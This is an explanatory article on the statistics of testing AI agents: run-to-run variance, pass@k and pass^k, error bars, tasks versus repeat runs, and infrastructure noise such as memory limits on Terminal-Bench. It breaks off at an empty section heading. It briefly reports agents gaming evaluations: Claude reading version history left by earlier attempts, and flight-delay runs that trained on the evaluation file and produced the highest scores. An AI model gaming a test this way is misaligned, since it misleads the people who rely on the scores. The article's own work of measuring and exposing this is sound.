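# Cost, run-to-run variance and small samples in tests of AI agents' capabilities

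## What a test of an AI agent measures, and the statistics it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools to run commands, read files and search the web, and reacting to the results. Developers and government institutes test agents to learn what they can do, including things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. These tests, called agentic assessments, give the agent tasks in a computer environment and score the outcome. Tasks have grown longer, and one attempt can take hours and use millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Testers can therefore run only a few tasks and a few attempts at each, often in the short time before a model's release. The same agent may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. How far to trust a published score depends on the number of tasks, the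 number of attempts at each and how much the results vary between attempts, and most of the arithmetic is simple.

### One run, from start to score

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. For example, each task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used suite of 500 coding tasks, is a real bug report from a public Python project. The tester starts a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that holds a copy of the project with the bug still in it. The scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps, sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model replies with some reasoning and a command. The scaffold executes the command in the sandbox, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back for the next reply. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the run hits a limit such as the token budget, the most text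 the agent may read and write in one run. Then a script runs the project's tests, and the run passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else has broken.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, made 60,000 such runs. The runs consumed 25.58 billion tokens and made 1.88 million tool calls, or about 426,000 tokens and 31 calls each, on tasks of modest length by 2026 standards. A run's transcript, the full record of what happened, is equivalent to dozens of pages of text, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

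The score normally depends on the state of the sandbox at the end of the run, not on the agent's own report. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. Code can check whether the reservation exists in the database. Code can't check a research report this way, so testers use a second model with a marking scheme, or human experts, who are slow and expensive. Scoring errors can be large, and more runs don't correct them. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a suite that tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when the correct answer was listed as "96.124991…". It scored 95% after testers fixed the tasks and used a less restrictive scaffold.

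By comparison, a model answers a multiple-choice question by reading a few hundred tokens and writing one letter. This takes seconds and costs a fraction of a cent, so a tester can ask thousands of questions. The tester can also remove chance from the score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that a model computes a probability for every possible next token, so the probability of the correct letter can itself be the score. An agent's chance of success can't be obtained this way because it depends on a long exchange with the sandbox. The tester can only estimate it by running the agent repeatedly and paying for each full run.

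### Why identical runs differ

A model writes by drawing each token at random from a list of weighted candidates. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely token. This is because computers round decimals, and the rounding depends on the order of the sums, which changes with the hardware and with the other requests the server is handling. When two candidates are nearly tied, a difference in the last decimal place can change which one the model picks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of one model typically first differed at the fifth token at its usual temperature, and at the 56th at temperature 0.

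The agent's surroundings add more randomness. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) list slow or unstable web services, rate limits, failing tools, and the scaffold's rules for retries and timeouts. Their experiments counted any query that ran past 120 seconds as a wrong answer, so a slow connection could turn a pass into a fail. Using a model as the judge also adds randomness.

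Small differences between runs matter more for agents than for quiz questions because they grow. Bjarnason and colleagues compared two runs of one model on the same task in Django, a web framework, at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens were identical. At the 94th, the runs diverged, with the first planning to search for a particular class and the second planning to check the source code. The first run then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

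### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent passes a given task with probability p on every run. Three measures are based on p, each averaged over the tasks in the suite. Pass@1 is the success rate, p. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, p^k. If p is 75%, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. Pass^k is the relevant measure for a company whose agent issues refunds, because the agent has to get every refund right. Pass@k is more useful for assessing the risk from an attacker who can retry many times.

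Nobody knows p, so testers estimate these quantities from n runs with c successes:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, and the fraction in the first line is the share of those picks that contain no success. For example, with six successes in ten runs and k = 3, there are 120 ways to pick three runs. Of these, 4 contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 comes to 97% and pass^3 to 17%. Putting the observed 60% straight into p^k instead gives 22% for pass^3. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut is too high on average, because in effect it can count the same successful run more than once.

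An agent can have the same pass@1 on two suites but very different pass@5 and pass^5. If it always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest, all three measures are 50%. If it has an even chance of passing every task on each run, pass@1 is still 50%, but pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%. Results vary only between tasks in the first suite, and only between runs of the same task in the second.

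### Error bars

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score and the true value it estimates. For a proportion p from n independent pass-or-fail results, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so an agent that passes 50 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The formula fails at the extremes. If an agent fails all ten of its runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an agent with a 26% chance of success per run would fail all ten about 5% of the time.

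A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, which here is about 40% to 60%. If testers repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling. A computer draws 100 tasks at random from the 100 in the suite, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. It does this thousands of times to see how much the score varies. Miller thinks the bootstrap is unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, but it is useful for quantities whose uncertainty has no simple formula.

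Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size. In Miller's worked example, a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true three-point gap between two models, if both answer the same questions and neither has any run-to-run noise. With the noise Miller assumes elsewhere, a test with one run per question would need about four times as many questions. Agent suites are much smaller. Nine of the benchmarks analysed in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) have between 33 and 307 tasks each.

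### More tasks or more runs

Now let n be the number of tasks and k the number of runs on each. Write p_i for the agent's chance of passing task i. Some tasks are harder than others, and the variance of p_i across tasks is the between-task variance, B. A single run on task i comes out as 1 or 0, with variance p_i(1 − p_i); the average of this over the tasks is the within-task variance, W. Averaging k runs on one task shrinks the luck of the individual runs to W/k but does nothing to the difficulty of the task. One task's average therefore varies around the overall mean with variance B + W/k. The suite score is the mean of n such averages, and if they are independent the variance falls by a factor of n:

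variance of the suite score = B/n + W/(nk)

The product nk is the total number of runs, which is roughly what the tester pays for. Fixing that total also fixes the second term, and the tester can then reduce the first term only by using more tasks.

Suppose a test has 100 runs, the variance between tasks (B) is 0.15, and the variance between runs of the same task (W) is 0.10. For pass-or-fail tasks, B and W add up to m(1 − m), where m is the mean score, so this agent passes half the time. One run on each of 100 tasks gives a variance of 0.0015 + 0.0010 and a standard error of 5 points. Ten runs on each of 10 tasks gives a variance of 0.015 + 0.001 and a standard error of 12.6 points, about two and a half times as large for the same number of runs.

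This is easy to miss because putting all 100 results of the second design into the formula for a proportion also gives 5 points. That calculation wrongly counts ten runs on one task as ten separate tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got a standard error of 7.3 points when they kept track of which task each run came from, but 2.5 points when they pooled the runs. Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled formula in their advice on confidence intervals, although they also derive the correct one and conclude from it that testers should add tasks before adding repeat runs. Miller explicitly, and correctly, rules out pooling.

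Repeated runs are still needed to tell B from W, because with one run per task a failure on a hopeless task looks the same as bad luck on an easy one. The relative sizes of B and W also vary a great deal in practice. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 long professional tasks and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them. With those figures, the formula gives a standard error of about 4.6 points for one run per task and 4.2 for five, a small improvement for five times the computing. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, GPT-6 Astra passed 42 of 50 tasks on all five runs and failed six on all five, which leaves almost no within-task variance to average away. In *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, the mid-range model GLM-5.1 had mixed results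 over five runs on 16 of 32 test points, so repeats reduce the standard error more for an agent like that one.

### The same tasks again, or other tasks of the kind

An interval around a score can answer two different questions: how the agent would do if it took these same tasks again, and how it would do on other tasks of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, call the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. For the first, the tasks are fixed and only the luck of the runs matters, so the variance is W/(nk). For the second, the tasks are themselves a sample, and another sample might have been easier or harder. That adds B/n, which is why the second interval is wider. Here is the same budget of 100 runs, split four ways:

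| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error, same tasks again | Standard error, other tasks of the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 3.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 20 | 5 | 3.2 points | 9.2 points |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 points | 12.6 points |

A tester can bring the values in the third column as close to zero as the budget allows by adding runs. But with ten tasks, the value in the fourth column stays above 12.2 points however many times the agent repeats them.

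Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with no run-to-run variance. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, each giving the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other 52, so the second is certainly better on those questions. But on another 100 questions of the same kind, the number right would typically shift by about five, so a lead of two is little evidence that the second model is better on such questions in general. Wang allows that sometimes only the fixed set matters, as with a driving test whose questions are public, or a famous unsolved problem. Some tests for dangerous capabilities are like this. Repeated runs show whether an agent can get through one particular simulated network. A claim about networks of that kind needs the wider interval, which can't be computed from a suite with a single task because there is no way to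 estimate B.

The wider interval also assumes, generously, that the tasks are independent random draws from the kind of work in question. Test designers mostly pick tasks by hand, and Milletarì and Kundu note that no number of extra attempts corrects an unrepresentative mix. Tasks that come in related groups also carry less information than the same number of independent tasks. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error. Runs may not be independent either. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history that earlier attempts had left in the environment.

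The formula leaves out the scaffold. A score measures a model and a scaffold together, but people routinely attribute it to the model alone. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably benchmarks rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Because most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, even an infinite supply of similar tasks would have raised reliability for the models by less than 0.10.

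## The same agent run ten times on the same coding tasks

The only way to find out how much an agent's score moves between identical runs is to repeat the runs. Bjarnason and colleagues did this in February 2026 with three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which gives the 60,000 runs mentioned earlier. (They count six agent configurations, because they treat each pair of model and scaffold as one agent.)

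Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is the same model with extra training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model. All three are open-weight and well behind the best models of late 2026. The team wrote one of the two scaffolds, nano-agent, so that no model could have trained on it. The other, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview's developers used it in training. The table gives the average score over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

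| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

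The best and worst of the ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% at its usual temperature. These ranges slightly overstate the noise, because a range tends to grow with the number of runs. If an agent's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, ten runs span about 4.6 points on average, while two runs differ by about 1.7.

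Temperature 0 didn't make the agents repeatable. The standard deviation was at least as large as at the usual temperature for all six pairs, and above 1.5 points for three of them. Ten runs only give a standard deviation to within about a quarter, so this is poor evidence that temperature 0 increases the variation. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

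*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of coding agents on web projects, reports a similar result from just two runs at temperature 0. One model flipped between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), and a second model flipped on 12.7% of 820 tasks. Two runs of a task with pass probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the flip rate estimates the within-task variance W, here about 0.06. That estimate includes any flips that the test machines caused.

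### Early differences, and which of them matter

In the Django example in the last section, two runs diverged at the 94th token and only one succeeded. Such early divergence was typical. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the first difference between runs always fell within the first 1% of a run. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the median first difference was at the ninth token at the usual temperature and at the 32nd at temperature 0.

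Most of these differences are probably harmless. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. The first difference in tool use came in the first two steps 60% of the time, which is less striking given that even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average. Runs often used the same tools in the same order but with different details, such as the wording of a search, and this had no detectable relation to success. However, 90% of runs were correct when the choice and order of tools stayed the same across runs, compared with 61% when they varied.

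Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce more variance, because early differences between runs have more time to grow. They didn't test this, and it may not be true of pass-or-fail scores. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, the within-task variance of its score is p(1 − p), which can't exceed 0.25 however long the task is. A longer task adds variance only if it moves p closer to one half.

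### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer changes an agent and wants to know whether it got better. Each version gets n runs of the whole suite, and the scores of single runs have standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By the usual convention, the developer accepts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a true difference δ to clear that bar 80% of the time, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

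runs per agent ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

With σ at 1.5 points, the median in the study, this comes to 35.3/δ². Rounding up, the developer needs 4 runs per agent to detect a 3-point difference, 9 to detect 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs per agent at the variability of the least variable configuration (σ = 0.7) and 51 at that of the most variable (σ = 1.8). Nine runs for each of two agents require 9,000 attempts at individual tasks, a serious expense for most academic groups.

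Many papers claim gains of 2 or 3 points from one run per agent. With σ at 1.5, the standard error of such a comparison is 2.1 points. The scores of two identical agents would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 or more about a sixth of the time. If the new agent really were 2 points better, the test would detect it only 16% of the time, and in about one comparison in six the better agent would get the lower score. A gain of this size from single runs is weak evidence of progress, though the new agent may still be better.

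Selecting the best result makes this worse. The best of ten runs of an unchanged agent will be, on average, 2.3 points above the agent's true score, so a researcher who tries ten meaningless tweaks and reports the best one can expect to report a gain about as large as a typical published one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluation, warns against picking the best run after seeing the results. It also cautions that the spread of 2.2 to 6.0 points applies to tasks, models and conditions like those of the study, so testers should measure their own. With the same within-task variance on 50 tasks instead of 500, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 89 runs of the suite, which is almost the same total number of attempts as 9 runs of 500 tasks.

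Some leaderboards now require repeated runs. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a suite of command-line tasks, requires at least five public trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

### Separating difficulty from inconsistency

The power calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it shows whether one agent is better on those tasks. For tasks of the same kind more generally, the between-task variance B matters too. Mustahsan and colleagues combine B and W in the intraclass correlation, or ICC, a measure that medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements agree:

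ICC = B / (B + W)

The ICC is 1 if an agent either always passes or always fails each task, and 0 if it has the same chance of passing every task. If two agents both score 73%, but one has an ICC of 0.66 and the other 0.30, the second is much less predictable on any given task.

The team ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires research and tool use. On the hardest of its three levels, GPT-4o got 6.6% right with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 got 44.2% right with an ICC of 0.63. They interpret this as a gain in both ability and consistency, and advise developers to trust an accuracy gain only if the ICC rises too.

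I think this advice is too strict, because the ICC is a ratio and can rise even when the noise increases. B and W add up to m(1 − m) for an average score m, which makes W about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5's results on these questions therefore varied about twice as much between runs. Its ICC was still higher because the questions differed more in difficulty for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now passes it half the time has clearly improved, even though it has become less consistent.

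The ICC is more useful for working out how much repeats can narrow the error bar. If a score is meant to generalize to other tasks of the same kind, unlimited repeats reduce its variance from (B + W)/n to B/n, so the error bar shrinks to √ICC times its single-run width. The standard deviations in the table above imply an ICC of about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, so repeats could narrow its error bar by at most 29%. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the ICC is about 0.74 and the most repeats could narrow the error bar is 14%.

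Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same 14% for the median of their 16 models. They gave each model 99 programming problems five times, with a single answer per attempt and no tools. About 80% of the problems came out the same way all five times. They conclude that two or three runs per problem are enough to estimate B and W. They also qualify the rule that new tasks are worth more than new runs, since somebody has to write and check each new task. If a task costs c times as much to make as a run costs to execute, the best number of runs per task is √(cW/B). If B and W are equal and a task costs 25 times as much as a run, the best number is five.

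### Why pass^8 falls more slowly than it should

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of the same task, to test customer service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and makes changes such as refunds and exchanges. A script then compares the final database with the correct one. On 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single run, but it succeeded on all eight runs for less than 25% of tasks, which would matter more to a shop.

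If every task had a 60% chance of success, pass^8 would be 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. The actual fall was much smaller because failures cluster on certain tasks. For example, an agent that always passes a fifth of the tasks, never passes another fifth and has a 70% chance on each of the rest would average 62% and have a pass^8 of about 23%. The tasks it always passes would contribute 20 of those 23 percentage points. The paper also reports running GPT-4 Turbo at least 40 times on each retail task and finding that success rates varied widely between tasks.

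The agents in the 60,000-run study show the same clustering. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym passed 34.4% of tasks on one run and 15.5% on all five runs. If every task had the same chance of success, it would have passed only 0.5% on all five. Because results vary between runs, retries help. At temperature 0, giving Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym five attempts instead of one raised its score by 24.9 points to about 60%, close to its single-run score in the better scaffold.

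Clustering also lets testers find the unstable tasks with a few repeat runs and read those transcripts first. In *AgentLens*, 60.5% of the run-to-run variance in the overall score came from whether the agent's final work passed formal checks, and much less came from the judge's opinion of it.

### Clearing a hurdle, then scoring well

Many tasks have a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Averaging these scores can hide whether unlucky runs failed completely or made a real attempt with a worse result. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, separate these two outcomes on four scientific tasks. In each, the agent has access to published specialist models, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images, and has to pick the right one and get it working.

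The team varied how much information the agent received, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt told it to check its work, its time limit and the size of the underlying model. They ran each of the 432 resulting configurations five times, for 2,160 runs per task. Among the runs that submitted an answer, they counted how many cleared a "hurdle" by beating a trivial score, such as random guessing, by a set margin. Then they looked at how much scores varied among the runs that cleared it.

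| Task | Runs that submitted an answer | Of these, failed the hurdle | Variance due to configuration, among runs that cleared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy distances | 76.3% | 53.8% | 36.2% |
| Astronomy quiz | 95.3% | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| DNA classification | 89.3% | 0.5% | 49.7% |
| RNA structure | 61.7% | 8.7% | 35.2% |

Without the split, a few very bad scores can account for most of the variance, because the calculation squares every deviation. On the galaxy task, most of the uncertainty is about whether the run works at all. Nearly every answer submitted on the DNA task meets the threshold, so the remaining uncertainty is about how good the answer is. A tester who reported only the average would miss this difference, as well as the runs that never submitted anything (38% on the RNA task).

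Wiedmann and colleagues pool the three tasks where the specialist model beats the general one, and attribute about 54% of the variance among runs that cleared the hurdle to chance differences between repeats. This figure isn't comparable with the ICCs above, because it measures run-to-run noise against differences between configurations, not between tasks. It also depends on which configurations the team chose. On the galaxy task, every submitted answer matched the specialist model's reference score when the agent had a full recipe, but around 90% failed the hurdle when it had no extra information. Some of an agent's apparent randomness therefore comes from having to guess at missing information.

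### Whether large gains need repeats

On a large suite, real progress is often big enough to see in a single run, which is one objection to repeating runs. By the formula above, one run per agent is enough once the true difference reaches about four standard deviations, or 6 points for σ = 1.5. Devstral-2, for example, scores almost 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, a difference large enough to see without ten runs.

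But what counts as large depends on σ, which is much larger when there are few tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in which an agent improves a program that predicts flight delays. They ran three agents with each of two models, 52 times per pairing. They then moved the agents to a larger model from the same family as one of the two. This raised the average score by seven standard errors, so the improvement was real, but it was still smaller than the standard deviation between runs. With one run of each, the smaller model would have scored higher 28% of the time. They estimate that ranking the agents against each other would take between 39 and 113 runs of each.

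Rule-breaking, as well as chance, can make a very high score from one run misleading. Ten of the original 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the file meant for evaluation, and these included the seven highest scores. The score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.715, the best run overall scored 0.829, and the best run that followed the rules scored 0.770. When one run scores far above the rest, its transcript and code are worth checking before anyone pays for more runs.

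### Whether newer models vary less

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task on GAIA and on 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answers. Its reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to faults and reworded instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly while accuracy has risen quickly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA, where Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as no more reliable than their predecessors.

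This claim covers more than noise in test scores. For instance, the consistency part lowers an agent's rating for solving a task by different routes in different runs, which has no effect on whether it passes. Outcome consistency is the component that bears on test scores. It is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. A task gets 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. An error in an early version of the paper gave every task with mixed results a zero, which made agents look less consistent than they were.

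The most accurate agents vary less on the corrected measure. The top four, with accuracy of 75% to 80%, have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, while the other eleven are between 0.55 and 0.80. With five runs per task, a consistency of 0.85 corresponds to a within-task variance of about 0.05, and a consistency of 0.69, typical of the other eleven, corresponds to about 0.10. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because an agent that passes 80% of tasks has less room to vary than one that passes half. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, also has a consistency of 0.80, because failing a task on every run counts as consistent.

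There is less evidence on the models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results in cua-speedrun, described earlier, barely varied between runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents build and update 32 web applications, Claude Fable 5's scores had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.025 for the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is very imprecise. Two equally variable models would show a gap this wide about one time in twenty, and a chance gap is more likely here because Fable 5 was the steadiest of all the models with repeated runs.

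Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but argue that agents rarely stay near 100% for long because testers keep writing harder tests as models improve. GPT-5's results on the hardest GAIA questions fit this argument. They varied more from run to run than GPT-4o's because GPT-4o failed nearly all of the questions, while GPT-5 passed almost half. Results on tests for dangerous capabilities will probably vary in the same way, since these tests matter most when a model is just starting to succeed.

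## How the test machines change the score

Repeating a test on one set of machines shows how much an agent's results vary, but not how much the score depends on the machines, because the same machines affect every run. If the sandbox has too little memory, a slow connection or a missing file, an agent can fail a task it could otherwise do, and the tester may record the failure as an ordinary wrong answer.

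### What every run needs from its sandbox

Each run normally gets its own container or virtual machine. A container is sealed off from the rest of the computer but shares its operating system. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer, which isolates the run better but takes more memory and starts more slowly. Limits on memory and processor use stop one agent from taking resources that other runs need, and a time limit ends runs that get stuck. The container or virtual machine also has to log every model call and command, because otherwise nobody can tell a crash from a wrong answer. After each run, the software deletes the container or virtual machine so that the next run starts from the same state.

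Network rules control what the agent can reach. Many tasks require software from the internet, but open access also lets agents find the answers. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports eight cases in which an agent taking AssistantBench, a test of web research, came across a task's answer in a public copy of the benchmark or in a research paper.

Kapoor and colleagues' project tests many agents under common conditions, and its software can start hundreds of virtual machines at once. This cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours, but it strained the resources the runs share. Model providers cap how many requests a customer can send, and parallel runs quickly reach the cap. Some agents neither retried nor reported the error when they hit it, so the software marked their answers wrong. Start-up delays, network traffic and server load also made the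 timing data unreliable. Getting reliable timings would require running tasks one after another, which would take weeks again.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0

*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster and got scores that didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

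Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed any container that exceeded it. A brief spike in memory use could therefore end a run that was about to succeed. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the limit.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The table shows the three settings with published error rates. The middle figure in the last column is the total of 6 points minus the later gain of nearly 4.

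| Resource ceiling | Runs with infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

According to Segato, extra resources mainly prevented crashes up to about three times the recommended amount. Most of the runs that crashed under the strict limit were unlikely to succeed anyway. Above that level, the tasks became easier because agents had enough memory to install large software packages and run heavy test suites. Between the last two rows of the table, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by nearly 4. Even if every rescued run had passed, about 2 points of the gain must have come from runs that hadn't crashed.

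One task, for example, requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models first install the standard Python data science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs very little memory. The limit therefore affects which model scores higher.

The evidence that tasks get no easier below the threefold ceiling is fairly weak. A gain as large as the one between the first two rows would arise by chance 40% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points and a 95% interval from roughly −3 to +7. Errors fell by 3.7 points over the same range, so a 2-point gain is also consistent with about half of the runs that no longer ended in an error going on to pass. Segato recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a separate,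 higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. This rule is weak when the calibration test is small and noisy, because almost any ceiling will then satisfy it.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. On 227 problems with ten runs each, increasing memory to five times the baseline raised the score by 1.54 points. Other Claude models also improved with more resources, but by different amounts. Anthropic has not tested other companies' models rigorously.

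Terminal-Bench has since changed its limits. For version 2.1, its maintainers modified 28 tasks. Snorkel AI, a company that contributes to the benchmark, reports that eight of these had too little memory, processing power or time for even the reference solutions to finish consistently. For version 4.0, the maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset the resources and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which the best models now rarely or never reach. They treat any change to an agent's resources as a new version that requires fresh runs. This policy is right but expensive, since Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion.

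### Why more runs don't remove these errors

Suppose an agent passes a share p of its runs when the sandbox works, and a share e of all runs crash for unrelated reasons. If crashes count as failures, the expected score is

p(1 − e)

With p at 60% and e at 5.8%, the expected score is 56.5%, which is 3.5 points too low. One run on each of 100 tasks gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 66%, which contains the true 60%. With 10,000 tasks, the interval narrows to between 55.5% and 57.5%, which excludes the true value. More tasks reduce the random error but not the bias, so the wrong score looks more certain.

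Leaving out the crashed runs is unreliable because it assumes they would have passed as often as the others, and on Terminal-Bench most of them apparently would have failed. Rerunning them until they finish has a similar problem if resource-heavy methods cause the crashes, because the agent gets new chances until it happens to pick a lighter one. A more cautious approach is to report a range, counting every crashed run as a failure for the lower end and as a pass for the upper end. Here the range is 56.5% to 62.3%, before allowing for chance.

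Running two agents on the same machines helps only if the machines limit both agents equally, and the Bayesian network task shows why they may not. The problem is worse if the agents ran on different machines. Moderate changes in resources moved Terminal-Bench scores by almost 2 points, and Segato advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless both setups are documented and match. Nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified, as calculated in the last section, but that difference could come from memory limits rather than the agents' abilities.

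Some machine effects average out when runs are spread over several days. Segato mentions that pass rates seem to change with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, although Anthropic hasn't measured this formally. The servers can also change permanently during a test. Kapoor and colleagues found that one provider, Together AI, had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name. Another service, OpenRouter, could by default send one request to a copy of a model that stored its numbers in 4 bits and the next to a copy that used 8.

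Problems with the environment are common in failed runs. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read 1,634 transcripts and flag cases where the environment hindered the agent, for example through a browser crash or a missing package. It flagged 56% of failed runs on AssistantBench, 44% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, and 40% on CORE-Bench. The shares for successful runs were 2%, 28% and 11%. (On SciCode, a run counted as successful if it solved any part of the task.) Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) says the environment caused problems in roughly 40% of all runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, but the original figures cover only failed runs. The share of all CORE-Bench runs must be below 40%, because only 11% of successful runs were flagged.

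These figures don't show how many failures the environment caused. On AssistantBench, the flag marked runs that ended without a final answer for certain reasons, and such runs fail almost by definition. The team checked samples of some other flags by hand and found that 87% to 100% were correct, but did not report a check of this one. An agent that met an obstacle might have failed anyway. To find out, testers would have to save the state of the run when the agent meets the obstacle, remove the obstacle and let the agent continue, which Kapoor and colleagues could not afford.

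### Reference solutions on four kinds of machine

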